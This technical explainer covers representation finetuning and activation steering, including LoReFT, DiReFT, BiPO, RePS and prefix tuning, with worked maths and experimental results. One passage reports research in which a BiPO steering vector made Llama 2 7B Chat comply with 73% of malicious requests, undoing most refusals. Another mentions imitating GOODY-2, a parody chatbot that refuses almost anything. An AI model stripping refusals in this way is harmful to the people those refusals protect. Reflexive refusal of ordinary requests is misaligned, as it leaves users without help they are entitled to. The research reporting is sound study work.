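If several positions share a function, the software adds their gradients. Rg is the part of g that lies inside the subspace, so the gradients for W and b contain information only about directions that R already covers. The term egᵀ contains all of g, so it can turn the subspace towards directions that affect the loss more. For a constant edit h + v, the gradient for v is g summed over the edited positions. Optimisation therefore builds a vector from how small changes to the hidden states affect the output, whereas extraction uses where those states lie.

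For example, if h = (2, 1, 0), R = (0.6, 0.8, 0), W = 0, b = 5 and g = (−1, 0, 1), then e = 3 and Rg = −0.6. A plain gradient step of size 0.1 raises b to 5.06 and moves R to (0.78, 0.74, −0.3). The third entry of R is no longer zero because the third entry of g is positive, which means that lowering the hidden state's third coordinate would lower the loss.

The new R has a length of 1.12, but LoReFT requires a length of 1. At rank 1, dividing R by its length fixes this and gives (0.70, 0.66, −0.27). At higher ranks, the rows must also stay perpendicular to each other. One option is to correct R after every step. Pyreft, the library released with LoReFT, instead lets the optimiser update an unconstrained matrix and computes R from it with a formula whose output always has orthonormal rows. This conversion takes time and memory, which DiReFT saves by dropping the constraint.

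Training Φ is much lighter than full finetuning, although both need a forward and a backward pass. For Φ, the backward pass can stop at the earliest edited layer because nothing before it is trained. Adam, the usual optimiser, stores two extra numbers for every trained parameter, which comes to about 13 billion for full finetuning of a 7-billion-parameter model and about 4 million for a typical LoReFT run. Total memory use doesn't shrink in the same proportion, because the software still has to keep the intermediate results of the layers that the gradient passes through.

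With little data, training can take seconds. Wu, Arora and colleagues trained a rank-4 edit at one layer and one position of Llama 2 Chat to imitate GOODY-2, a parody chatbot that finds a reason to refuse almost any question. They made 100 passes over five examples and finished within 30 seconds on one GPU.

### Classification

For classification, Wu, Arora and colleagues used RoBERTa, a model that reads a whole text at once and doesn't generate any. They trained a small network, called a head, on top of it. The head takes the first token's hidden state after the last layer, h₁, and turns it into a probability for each class:

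softmax(Wₒ tanh(W_d h₁ + b_d) + bₒ)

Training minimizes the negative log-probability of the correct class, updating the head and the interventions together. The head is far larger than the interventions. In the smaller RoBERTa, where d is 768, one rank-1 LoReFT function in each of the 12 layers makes 18,444 parameters in total. If W_d is square, as in RoBERTa's standard head, W_d and b_d alone have 590,592. The published parameter percentages exclude the head, so they understate how much of the system is trained, though other finetuning methods also need a head for these tasks.

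### How many parameters, and where to put them

One LoReFT function has 2rd + r parameters, with rd each for R and W and r for b. With r = 8 and d = 4,096, that is 65,544 parameters. One function in each of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers gives 2,097,408 parameters, or 0.031% of the model. The LoRA baseline in the same comparison trained 0.826%, about 27 times as many. Editing more positions adds no parameters if the positions share a function.

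Wu, Arora and colleagues edited the first p and last s tokens of each prompt, trying values from p = s = 1 to p = s = 11. If a prompt is too short for both groups, each group gets at most about half of it. The researchers chose p, s, the layers, the rank and whether to share functions by testing LLaMA-7B on 300 held-out arithmetic problems, then reused the settings for the 13B model and for commonsense questions.

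The search led to different designs for the two methods:

| | LoReFT | DiReFT |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 8 | 16 |
| Edited layers | all 32 | 8 |
| Functions per layer | 1 | 2 |
| Parameters | 2,097,408 | 2,097,408 |

The rank for LoReFT and the two functions per layer for DiReFT are inferred from the published parameter percentages. The formal definition of the version without sharing gives every position a separate function. With 11 positions at each end of the prompt, that would give DiReFT 23 million parameters, over ten times the reported number. The reported number fits one function for all the positions at the start of the prompt and another for all those at the end, which also matches the paper's remark that sharing halves the count. The two designs also differ in rank and layers, so a comparison of the tuned methods reflects those differences as well as their formulas.

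The paper's advice to users is as follows:

- Edit several positions, because a single one always did worse. Editing too many can slow down training.
- Start with all layers and then remove some if the parameter count matters.
- Start with a rank below 32, for example 4. Higher ranks don't always help, probably because they train more slowly.
- Share functions between positions wherever possible, which saves parameters and sometimes improves results.
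- Leave the learning rate, dropout and similar settings until last, since they matter much less.

The advice on rank reflects the gap between what an edit can express and what training finds. A rank-32 function can produce every edit that a rank-4 function can, so if it does worse on the training data, the optimiser has missed parameters that would do at least as well. If it does worse only on new data, it may have fitted accidental features of the examples. Bao and colleagues saw the second problem with a rank-1 ReFT edit trained on 72 examples for Gemma 2 2B, which steered the model on the training instructions but not on unseen ones.

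Other methods also learn where to intervene. *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) first trains a rescaling of every attention head's output, with a penalty that keeps the changes small, and selects the heads with the largest changes. It then trains a vector to add to each selected head's output. JoLA (Lai, Fraser and Titov, 2025) merges the two stages into one training run. It learns the vectors and scales together with gates that determine which heads to edit and whether to add a vector, rescale the output or do both.

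### Training on pairs of responses

Plain language modelling raises the probability of one given answer. Two later objectives instead compare two answers to the same question, for different reasons.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, were dissatisfied with extracting vectors from hidden states. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat one of the multiple-choice questions used for contrastive activation addition, about whether to keep a hoard of gold secret from the authorities. They appended the letter of the dishonest option, added the extracted vector for wealth-seeking and let the model continue. The model replied that it could not recommend this option and praised honesty. The hidden state at the letter evidently didn't represent an inclination to act on that option, yet contrastive activation addition averages such states. Ye and colleagues' low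 scores for the last token of an answer support the same conclusion.

Cao and colleagues' objective, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), uses complete written responses. Each example has a question q, a response r_T that shows the target behaviour and a response r_O that shows the opposite. BiPO adapts direct preference optimisation, a common way to finetune a whole model on human preferences, and trains only v. Let Δ_T be the amount by which adding v raises the log-probability of r_T, and Δ_O the same for r_O. The loss is

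−log σ(β(Δ_T − Δ_O))

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when v helps the target response more than its opposite. Training starts at v = 0, where both changes are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69.

At each step, BiPO also chooses at random whether to add v and favour r_T or subtract v and favour r_O. This trains v to work in both directions, so users can reverse the behaviour by flipping the sign of the strength.

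Cao and colleagues tested whether adding a vector could make Llama 2 7B Chat comply with malicious requests. The model complied with none of them when unedited or when steered with a contrastive activation addition vector, but BiPO's vector raised compliance to 73%. A vector extracted from freeform text instead of multiple-choice questions also gave 0%, so the question format can't be the only reason extraction failed. Since all three methods add a fixed vector, the difference must come from which vector they add and where. BiPO's result also shows that adding a suitable fixed vector can undo most of this model's refusals.

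*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) criticised language modelling as a training objective for steering. Developers train chat models on preferences between responses, and the team suspected that steering methods did badly because their training ignored these preferences. They also thought that BiPO keeps the edited model too close to the original. Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), compares a response that contains a chosen concept with an ordinary response to the same instruction. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the instruction is a programming question, the original model would assign the first response an extremely low probability.

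BiPO's loss measures improvement over the original model, so it can be close to zero while the ordinary response is still far more probable than the bridge one. Suppose both responses have 50 tokens, and the unedited model gives the ordinary one a log-probability of −50 and the bridge one −130. An edit raises the bridge response to −80 and leaves the other unchanged. With β = 0.1, the value Wu, Yu and colleagues used for BiPO, the loss is −log σ(0.1 × 50), or 0.007. Further training can barely reduce this loss, although the ordinary response is still about 10 trillion times more probable.

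RePS compares the edited model's own log-probabilities, divided by the length of each response:

Δ⁺ = β⁺ × (log-probability of the concept response / its length) − (log-probability of the ordinary response / its length)

The weight β⁺ is the original gap between the two log-probabilities, or 1 if the gap is smaller than that. In the example, β⁺ is 80, Δ⁺ is 80 × (−1.6) + 1 = −127, and the loss −log σ(Δ⁺) is 127. RePS therefore still has a large gradient where BiPO's is nearly zero. It still depends partly on a reference model, since β⁺ comes from the unedited model. With a weight this large, the ordinary response contributes very little, and this half of the objective behaves much like heavily weighted language modelling on the concept response. Any advantage over plain language modelling could therefore come partly from the weighting rather than the comparison between the two responses.

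The other half of RePS trains the vector for suppression. It favours the ordinary response while applying a different edit:

h → h − (max(v·h, 0)/|v|²)v

This edit removes the component of h along v if it is positive and otherwise does nothing. BiPO assumes that −v produces the opposite behaviour, which makes sense for pairs such as seeking and avoiding power. A topic like the Golden Gate Bridge has no obvious opposite, and suppressing it only requires removing it. Like Zou and colleagues' sign-based operation, this edit isn't affine, so LoReFT can't express it. When Wu, Yu and colleagues trained LoRA or ReFT edits with RePS, they used negative strengths instead of this edit.

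They also varied the strength, α, during training. For the Gemma 2 models, they drew α at random at each step from the even numbers between 2 and 20. Bao and colleagues explain that this range is chosen to make αv about as long as a typical hidden state at that layer. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that varying α made training considerably more stable, and they also did so for plain language modelling to keep the comparison fair.

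Preference training needs more data and time than language modelling. The usual steering datasets held only one response per instruction, so Wu, Yu and colleagues had a language model write the missing ordinary responses, which gave 72 pairs per concept. On Gemma 2 2B, Bao and colleagues needed about 1.5 minutes to train a vector with language modelling and up to 8 minutes with a preference objective.

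Reinforcement learning trains the vector without target responses. The edited model writes answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training adjusts the vector to make highly rated answers more likely.

### The cost of running an edit

While a model processes a prompt, it stores the keys and values that later tokens use for attention in the KV cache. An edit to a prompt token changes what goes into the cache at all later layers. The model reads from this altered cache as it generates the response, so Φ doesn't have to run again. An edit that also covers generated tokens, as in contrastive activation addition or RED, has to run again for every new token.

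The added computation is negligible whether the edit applies to a few tokens or to all of them. Bao and colleagues calculate that adding a vector at one layer of Llama 2 7B increases the computation for a token by about 0.00003%. For a 20-token prompt and a 128-token response, editing four prompt tokens takes 1/37 of the operations needed to edit all 148 tokens. A written instruction takes much more computation in this setting. A 100-token instruction before the 20-token prompt accounts for about 84% of the computation used to read the input, though its share becomes small when the prompt is long.

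The edits take longer to run than their operation count suggests. Wu, Arora and colleagues applied rank-8 edits to the last prompt token in ten layers of LLaMA-7B and measured a delay of about 0.05 seconds over 256 generated tokens. A modern GPU completes the million or so operations in these edits in far less time, so most of the delay probably comes from the software, which has to interrupt the model's normal computation at every edited layer.

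Merging LoRA matrices into the model's weights avoids even this delay. An edit at selected positions can't be merged because a layer applies the same weights to every token, so a weight change that reproduced an edit at the last prompt token would also change the hidden states of all the other tokens.

Only some of the edits that apply at every position can be merged into the model's weights. A constant vector can be added to the bias of the MLP's output, just as the vector from inference-time intervention can be added to the attention bias. An input-dependent edit such as LoReFT adds a term Mh, where M is a matrix and the block output h is the sum of the state after attention and the MLP's output. The part of Mh that depends on the MLP's output can be merged into the MLP's last weight matrix. The part that depends on the state after attention can't be merged, because that state is added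 directly to the block output without passing through a weight matrix.

Wu, Yu and colleagues point out that merging LoRA matrices into the model's weights is impractical for a server that offers many adaptations of one model, because each request may need a different adaptation. Such a server has to keep the matrices separate and multiply by them at every token, whereas an edit to only the prompt's hidden states runs once per request.

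## What the mathematics says about hidden-state edits and weight updates

Some hidden-state edits are equivalent to weight changes. Adding a vector v to the block output at every position has the same effect as adding v to the output bias of that layer's MLP, since the bias goes into the same sum. Llama-style models have no such bias, so storing v in the weights requires adding one. This adds almost no computation but changes the architecture.

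A change ΔW to a weight matrix shifts the matrix's output by ΔWx, where x is the matrix's input. If ΔW has rank 1, it is the product of a column u and a row a, and the shift is (a·x)u. A rank-1 LoRA update therefore adds a steering vector u whose strength, a·x, depends on the input. A rank-r update adds r such vectors, each with its own strength.

Without a bias, a weight update can add the same nonzero vector for every input only if some vector a has the same nonzero dot product with every input. For the inputs (1, 2) and (1, −3), a = (1, 0) works because both dot products are 1. For (1, 2) and (−1, −2), no a works because the two dot products are always negatives of each other, so they can be equal only if both are zero.

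Most weight matrices are inside attention or the MLP, with nonlinear steps between them and the block output. Finding the hidden-state edit that matches a weight update requires tracing the update's effect through those steps.

### Editing before and after the MLP

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, did this for the gated MLP found in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Two matrices, W_g and W_u, expand the input x into longer vectors, and a third, W_d, shrinks the result back to d numbers:

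MLP(x) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g x) × (W_u x)

Here φ is a nonlinear function of each entry, and × multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Suppose finetuning changes all three matrices slightly. To first order, which means ignoring products of small changes, the product rule gives

- change in m = φ′(W_g x) × (W_u x) × (ΔW_g x) + φ(W_g x) × (ΔW_u x)
- change in output = (ΔW_d)m + W_d(change in m)

If someone instead keeps the weights and adds a small vector Δx to the MLP's input, the changes are

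- change in m = φ′(W_g x) × (W_u x) × (W_g Δx) + φ(W_g x) × (W_u Δx)
- change in output = W_d(change in m)

The two changes in m have the same form, but the second pair has no term corresponding to (ΔW_d)m. Adila and colleagues conclude that an edit before the MLP can't account for updates to W_d.

For any single token, some edit Δx before the MLP may well produce the same shift as the missing term, (ΔW_d)m. Adila and Cooper point out in an earlier blog post, *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, that such an edit can't produce outputs outside the column space of W_d, but W_d has more columns than rows, so its column space is normally the whole d-dimensional space. But this Δx would have to vary between tokens in a complicated, nonlinear way, which a constant or low-rank affine edit can't do. Even the updates to W_g and W_u are hard to match term by term, because the same Δx would have to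 satisfy both W_g Δx = ΔW_g x and W_u Δx = ΔW_u x.

An edit after the MLP changes the output y = W_d m directly, so a freely chosen vector can match (ΔW_d)m and any other change to y. A linear edit that adds My, for some matrix M, has exactly the same effect as the weight update ΔW_d = MW_d, however large the update is. Li and colleagues, in their atlas of finetuning methods, prove that rank-r linear edits after a matrix reproduce only those LoRA updates whose rows lie in the row space of the original matrix. This covers every LoRA update if the matrix is square and invertible, but W_d is neither, so linear edits can't reproduce some updates to it.

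For example, suppose m has two entries, y has one, and W_d = (1, 1). Then m = (3, 1) and m = (2, 2) both give y = 4. The update ΔW_d = (1, −1) adds 2 to y in the first case and 0 in the second. No function of y, even a nonlinear one, can produce both changes, because y is the same in both cases.

### Why edit the block output?

The MLP's output is added to the residual stream to form the block output, and an edit can come before or after that addition. Adila and colleagues prefer to edit after it, partly because the MLP's output in a small Llama model measured 40 to 70% as large as the block output, depending on the layer. They infer that edits to the MLP's output cover at most 70% of what finetuning changes.

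The measurement doesn't support that conclusion, because it compares the sizes of two outputs, not the changes finetuning makes to them. A vector added to the MLP's output also reaches the block output intact, so a freely chosen vector can make any change to the block output from either place, as the paper's appendix acknowledges.

Their better reason is that an input-dependent edit can use information in the block output that the MLP output lacks. In the extreme case where W_d = 0, the MLP's output is always zero, so any edit computed from it must add the same vector for every token. An edit computed from the block output can still vary, because the block output includes the state after attention.

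On the other hand, what each part contributed can't always be recovered from the sum. Adila and colleagues prove a theorem about how well a linear edit at the block output can imitate a given linear edit after the MLP. Over a set of tokens, the best imitation is a linear regression that uses the entries of the block output to predict the vectors the original edit would add. The theorem gives the share of those vectors, by squared length, that the regression fails to predict. This share depends on principal angles, which measure how far apart two subspaces point, with more weight on directions in which the original edit is large. The imitation is perfect when all the angles are zero and fails completely when they are all 90°.

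For example, with d = 1 and two tokens, let the MLP outputs be 1 and 0 and the states after attention be 0 and 1, so both block outputs are 1. Doubling the MLP's output adds 1 to the first token and 0 to the second. An edit at the block output must add the same amount to both tokens because their block outputs are equal, and the closest match is to add ½ to each. The squared error is then ½, compared with a total squared change of 1. The squared sine of the 45° angle between the lists (1, 0) and (1, 1) is also ½.

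So each place allows some edits that the other doesn't. Adila and colleagues expect editing the block output to lose little if the MLP roughly preserves which tokens resemble each other.

In their blog post, Adila and Cooper also tried to copy a finetuned model directly. They took the difference between the finetuned and original hidden states at each layer. These differences lay close to a low-dimensional subspace, which suggests that a low-rank edit might reproduce them. But when they replaced the differences with the best linear function of the original hidden states, the output probabilities were about as far from the finetuned model's as ReFT's were, and often further. Differences that lie in a low-dimensional subspace can still depend nonlinearly on h.

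### Functions that need both kinds of change

Adila and colleagues also give an example of functions that neither a block-output edit nor a weight update can express alone. They write a layer as x + WF(x), where x is the part that skips the MLP and F(x) holds the MLP's features just before its last matrix. Updating W changes the weight on the features but leaves x as it is, whereas a linear edit at the block output multiplies the whole sum.

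In their two-dimensional case, F(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the unmodified layer outputs (x + F(x), 0). The table shows the outputs each kind of change can produce, where training sets the constants c₁ and c₂.

| Change | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight update | x + c₁F(x) | c₂F(x) |
| Edit at the block output | c₁(x + F(x)) | c₂(x + F(x)) |
| Both | c₁x + c₂F(x) | 0 |

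Suppose the task requires the absolute value of x in the first coordinate, which is −x + 2F(x). The weight update alone fails because F(x) is 0 for negative x, so it leaves x unchanged, with the wrong sign. The edit alone fails because it produces a function that rises on both sides of zero or falls on both sides, while the absolute value falls and then rises. Adding a constant doesn't fix either method. Using both gives the absolute value, because the weight update turns the first coordinate into x − 2F(x) and the edit multiplies it by −1.

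The example assumes that F is fixed, but finetuning usually changes the weights that compute F too. In a real model, x and F(x) rarely occupy exactly the same directions, so a linear edit could separate them, though Adila and colleagues note that this may require very large coefficients.

When a LoRA update and a block-output edit were trained together, both at first learned to push the output in nearly the same directions, because each gradient is the remaining error multiplied by that component's own input. The edit was therefore restricted to directions perpendicular to LoRA's output. Across three models and three datasets, this combination beat full finetuning, LoRA alone and the edit alone in three of the nine cases, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, and tied for best in two. In the case with the 0.1-point lead, repeated runs of the combination varied by about 0.5 points. The extra expressiveness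 shown in the example made little difference on these tasks.

### Tests against full finetuning

For their main experiments, Adila and colleagues trained a rank-8 edit at the block output of every layer:

h → h + W₂W₁h

The experiments used four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and six datasets, covering commonsense and reading questions, mathematics, and ListOps (evaluating long nested expressions). The edit trained about 0.04% of the model's parameters, and its average score was within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full finetuning, depending on the model. LoRA, which trained roughly ten times as many parameters, ranged from 2.2 points below full finetuning to 0.8 above. ReFT, with the same rank and number of layers as the new edit, fell short by 2.8 to 10.9 points.

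*ReFT* applies its edit after the whole layer has finished, so LoReFT already acts at the block output. The blog post instead describes ReFT as editing the MLP's output before the addition, and attributes its lower scores to that position. The formula can't explain the lower scores either. The new edit is DiReFT without the constant term, and LoReFT can express everything DiReFT can, so LoReFT can make any change to a hidden state that the new edit can.

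The paper's appendix suggests a different cause, the number of token positions each method edits. Adila and colleagues let ReFT edit either the last prompt token or the first seven and last seven, and chose between these by tuning. They describe their own edit as a module on the block output and mention no restriction on positions, so it presumably acts on every token, including generated ones. ReFT's results on ListOps fit this explanation. Most tokens of a long expression lie outside the 14 edited positions, and ReFT fell 16.9 points behind full finetuning with the 1B Llama model. But editing few positions didn't always hurt, since ReFT scored slightly above full finetuning on both mathematics datasets with Qwen3 4B.

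Results for smaller edits are also evidence against the formula. The table gives average differences from full finetuning, in points, for ReFT and two smaller versions of the block-output edit, one with rank 1 and one that adds a single trained vector in each layer.

| Model | ReFT, rank 8 | Block-output edit, rank 1 | Constant vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −6.5 | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −10.9 | −1.5 | −4.7 |
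| Qwen3 4B | −4.7 | −2.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.8 | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The constant vector did better than rank-8 ReFT on all four models, although a LoReFT function of any rank can add a constant vector. ReFT's lower scores must come from the positions it edits or from how it was trained.

ReFT's starting point may cause problems in training. Li and colleagues note that Pyreft, the ReFT library, initializes R, W and b to values that don't cancel out. Before the first training step, the edit overwrites r coordinates of each edited state with a random affine function of h, whereas LoRA starts from the unmodified model.

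The gap almost disappeared in a test of instruction following. Adila and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 52,000 instructions and compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Rank-16 ReFT in all layers won 10.96% of the comparisons, their own linear edit won 11.00%, and full finetuning won 11.49%. The standard errors were about half a percentage point. A smaller ReFT setup, with rank 4 in four layers, won 9.50%.

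Higher ranks and nonlinear edits added little. On Winogrande, a dataset of two-option questions, the nonlinear edit did about as well as the linear one on Qwen3 models from 1.7B up, and scores were stable across ranks. On the 0.6B model, higher ranks made results worse and more variable. In the instruction test, the nonlinear edit won 11.34% and the linear edit 11.00%, which isn't a clear difference. In reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, the linear edit reached 84.3%, the nonlinear one 84.7% and LoRA 81.5%. Before training, the model, a 1.5B model distilled for reasoning, scored only 10.2%. That is very low for such a model, so much of the gain probably came from learning to finish within the length limit or to format its answers.

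Some of the averages are less informative than they look. The fully finetuned Gemma model scored 51.4% on Winogrande, where guessing gives 50%, so a small gap on that dataset means little. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their theory holds only for small changes and that their results don't separate the benefit of editing the block output from the benefit of editing every layer. They also did not study speed, memory or performance on data unlike the training data.

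### LoRA on the identity matrix

The residual stream has no weights for LoRA to modify, but Li and colleagues get around this by treating the stream as if each layer multiplied it by the identity matrix I. Rearranging LoReFT's formula gives

Φ(h) = (I + Rᵀ(W − R))h + Rᵀb

On a single hidden state, LoReFT is a LoRA update to the identity matrix I, which the original architecture doesn't contain. Rᵀ is the thin matrix B, and W − R is A. Appending b to A as an extra column accounts for the constant term.

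By the same analysis, the edit can vary in r(2d + 1 − r) independent ways. For r = 8 and d = 4,096 this is 65,480, while LoReFT has 65,544 parameters, so almost none are redundant. The constant term Rᵀb has to lie in the same r directions as the rest of the edit, so an unrestricted bias vector would add d − r, or 4,088, degrees of freedom.

LoRA matrices merge into the weights they modify, but LoReFT edits hidden states, which aren't stored as weights. Even if LoReFT edited every position, an edit in the middle of the network would be hard to merge into the weights that follow. Every component that receives the edited state would need adjusting, and the state also passes through normalisation steps and directly into later sums, which have no weight matrix to adjust.

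Li and colleagues list some edits that can be merged into the weights. A linear edit directly after the embedding can go into the embedding table if the model doesn't reuse the table to produce its output. A rotation at any depth can be merged in models whose normalisation only rescales the state by its length, apart from fixed scales that the next weights can absorb. The user rotates the embedding table, adjusts every earlier layer to read and write rotated states, and leaves the later layers unchanged. This works because a rotation doesn't change lengths, so each normalisation step produces the same result, but rotated. LoReFT's edit usually changes lengths. Li and colleagues know of no way to merge it and leave open whether one exists.

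### What a prefix can add that LoRA cannot

Prefix tuning gives each attention layer m trained key–value pairs, to which the real tokens can attend. Attention multiplies each token's input by a matrix W_V to get a value vector, then outputs weighted averages of the value vectors, so its output always stays within their span. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) compares the expressiveness of prefix tuning and LoRA in a single layer by how many new, independent directions each can add to that span.

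Suppose the inputs in the context span t dimensions. A rank-r LoRA update to W_V adds ΔW_V x to each token's value, where x is the token's input. These additions are linear functions of the inputs and ΔW_V has rank r, so they can add up to min(t, r) directions. Prefix values don't depend on the inputs, so m of them can add m directions, if that many remain unused. LoRA on the query and key matrices alone adds none, since it only changes the attention weights used to average the values.

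In their example, all inputs are multiples of one vector, so t = 1. The layer must output one new direction for tokens of one class and a perpendicular one for tokens of the other. LoRA can add only one direction, however high its rank. Two prefix values can point in the two target directions, and training the prefix keys can make each token attend to the right value.

Few real prompts are like this. A prompt of a few hundred varied words usually has t well above r, so the comparison is between m and r. Gupta and colleagues point out that prefixes often have 16 to 4,096 vectors, while LoRA ranks are commonly 4 to 128. But m key–value pairs contain 2md numbers, as does a rank-m LoRA update to a square W_V. At equal size, prefix tuning adds more new directions than LoRA only if t is small or if LoRA uses some of its parameters on other matrices.

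Li and colleagues, following earlier work, show that a prefix never changes the ratios in which a token attends to the real tokens, given the same inputs to the layer. If two tokens receive 0.6 and 0.4 of the attention without a prefix, and a prefix takes half, they receive 0.3 and 0.2. LoRA on the query and key matrices can change this ratio.

Trained prefixes use the extra directions. Gupta and colleagues found that typically 70 to 90% of the prefix values' squared length lay outside the main directions of the model's own values. The final hidden states also had an effective rank about 20% higher than with LoRA or full finetuning. Full finetuning has no rank limit, so LoRA's rank limit alone can't explain this difference.

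The same count applies to hidden-state edits, which Gupta and colleagues don't discuss, if we ignore normalisation. A rank-r affine edit to the inputs of the attention layer can add up to min(t + 1, r) directions, because its constant term doesn't depend on the inputs. In their example, a rank-2 LoReFT edit could reach both target directions. Separate constant vectors at different positions could add one direction each, much as prefix values do.

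### When is a fixed vector enough?

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, give conditions under which adding a fixed vector v is as good as any instruction in the prompt. They consider one prompt and one hidden state h, at a given layer and position. Let g be a score for the target behaviour, such as the log-odds of a refusal, and let s be its gradient, the rate at which g changes with each number in h. Adding v, scaled by α, to h changes g by about α(s·v). The error is at most ½Mα²|v|², where M bounds how sharply g curves near h.

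For a vector of fixed length, the best direction is s, the gradient of the score the edit is meant to raise. If the edit must also preserve another score, such as the accuracy of the answer, the best direction is s minus its component along that score's gradient. The length of this remainder, H, is |s| times the sine of the angle between the two gradients. Preserving the other score therefore doesn't reduce the edit's effect when the angle is 90°, but halves it when the angle is 30°.

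Suppose an instruction in the prompt works only by moving h, moves it by at most B, and preserves the other score to first order. Cai and colleagues prove that, to first order, the instruction can raise g by at most BH, and that a vector of length B in the best direction raises g by that much. With B = 1, H = 2 and M = 0.5, the vector raises g by between 1.75 and 2.25, and no such instruction can raise it by more than 2.25.

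Besides changing h, a real instruction can affect later layers through their attention to its tokens. Cai and colleagues define each later layer's contribution as the change in g when that layer uses the prompted context instead of the original one. If these contributions add up to more than a threshold, the instruction beats every vector of length B or less that preserves the other score. When the instruction already moves h in the best direction, the threshold is M²B³/(2H), or about 0.06 in the example, so even a small effect through attention is enough.

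These results cover a vector added once, at one position. In practice, steering methods usually add the vector at every generated token, and the theorem doesn't account for this repeated influence. Cai and colleagues therefore present the second route only as a possible explanation for why prompting did better than steering in their instruction-following tests.

The theorem also allows the best vector to differ between prompts, and Cai and colleagues give no bound on how much worse a single shared vector can do. To first order, a constant edit raises g on every prompt only if v·s is positive on every prompt. If two prompts have gradients s and −s, any vector that raises g on one lowers it on the other. A rank-1 LoReFT edit could raise g on both by moving the two hidden states in opposite directions, as long as the states differ.

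## Experiments that vary the formula, the rank and the positions

An appendix to *ReFT* (2024) contains the most direct test of the formula. Wu, Arora and colleagues trained six versions of the intervention function on arithmetic problems, using two models from 2023, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, and measured accuracy on four test sets. Each number is the percentage accuracy averaged over the four sets and three training runs.

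| Formula | What it can do | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| h + Rᵀb | add one vector | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | set r coordinates to fixed values | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| h + Rᵀ(Wh + b) | any affine edit of rank r | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b − W₂h) | any affine edit of rank r | 42.4 | 49.0 |
| DiReFT | any affine edit of rank r | 40.6 | 48.0 |
| LoReFT | any affine edit of rank r | 42.6 | 49.6 |

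The last four formulas express the same functions, so the differences in their scores must come from training and settings. Three of them score within 0.6 points of each other on both models, about as much as repeated runs of one formula varied. Dropping only the subtraction of Rh, or only the requirement that the rows of R be orthonormal, therefore had no measurable effect on the score. DiReFT drops both and scores about two points lower on the 7B model, but it was also the only version that didn't run with LoReFT's settings. It had twice the rank and edited a quarter as many layers.

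The first two formulas can express only some of the edits that LoReFT can, and they did worse. On the 7B model, the constant edit scored 11.3 points below LoReFT. Its rank is nominally 8, but it adds only a single fixed vector in each layer, which gives it 4,096 degrees of freedom per layer. Setting eight coordinates to fixed values has about 32,700, and LoReFT has about 65,500. The constant edit's lower score could therefore come from ignoring the hidden state, from having a sixteenth of LoReFT's degrees of freedom, or both. A rank-1 LoReFT run would have helped to separate these explanations, because it has only twice the constant edit's degrees of freedom, but the table doesn't include one.

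Sharing one edit across positions may explain another part of the gap. LoReFT's settings use one function per layer for all edited positions, so the constant edit has to add the same vector to the first and last tokens of the prompt, while LoReFT can add different vectors because the tokens' hidden states differ. If every prompt opens with the same template, the hidden states at the first positions are identical across prompts. LoReFT then adds the same vector at each of those positions every time, and a constant edit with a separate vector for each position could do the same. Compared with such an edit, input-dependence can help only at positions where the hidden state varies from prompt to prompt.

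Newer results also suggest that 11 points overstates the loss from a constant edit. The constant vectors that Adila and colleagues trained in every layer came within five points of full finetuning on average, although the tasks were different and the vectors were probably applied at every position.

On the 13B model, most of the gain came from letting the edit depend on the state at all. Moving from a constant edit to fixed values added 7.9 points, and moving from fixed values to a full affine edit added another 0.6 to 2.2.

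AQuA, one of the four test sets, is little help in comparing the formulas. Its questions have five options, so guessing gives 20%, and every formula scored between 14% and 25%. Leaving AQuA out widens the gap between the constant edit and LoReFT on the 7B model to 12.7 points, so the order of the formulas doesn't depend on AQuA.

The ablation covers only one family of tasks, which the team chose because it was the hardest for LoReFT and quick to train. The settings also favour LoReFT, since the team had tuned them for it on one of the same datasets. Such settings affect the scores. When the team cut LoReFT's training from 12 passes over the data to 3 and halved the batch size, its average on the 7B model fell from 42.6 to 39.3. A constant edit with its own learning rate might recover a few points, but it would need far more than that to match LoReFT.

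### Rank, layers and the number of positions

*ReFT* lists the best rank, layers and positions from each search, but not the scores of the settings that lost. Low ranks won throughout. For LoReFT, the arithmetic search covered ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64, and rank 8 was selected. The instruction-following search covered ranks 1 to 6, and rank 4 was selected. On GLUE, a set of text classification tasks, rank 1 beat rank 2 on every dataset. Halving the rank in the instruction-following test lowered the win rate against an older OpenAI model, as scored by a judge model, from 85.6% to 84.1%.

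LoReFT worked best on arithmetic and GLUE when it edited every layer, whereas editing four of 32 layers was enough for instruction following. The best number of positions varied more. Instruction following worked best with edits to the first five and last five prompt tokens, while on GLUE the best number ranged from 1 to 11. Editing the first token alone worked best on MNLI, one of the largest GLUE datasets, for both sizes of RoBERTa, which contradicts the LoReFT paper's advice that editing a single position is always worse. RoBERTa may be a special case, since its classification head reads the first token's state directly.

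The advice to keep the rank low needs revising. Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026), who include several members of the original team, found in *PreFT* that higher ranks didn't steadily improve the old LoReFT. They traced this to the original software, which starts training with a random edit, so the first steps go into repairing the damage. They instead start with W equal to R and b at zero, which makes LoReFT's initial edit exactly zero. Starting DiReFT with one of its two matrices and b at zero does the same.

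They also multiplied the edit by 1/√r. In its first step, Adam changes every trained number by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. Each of the r coordinates of the edit therefore moves by about the same amount, and the edit's length is proportional to √r. Without the correction, a rank-16 edit is four times as long after one step as a rank-1 edit, so a learning rate that suits one rank is wrong for another.

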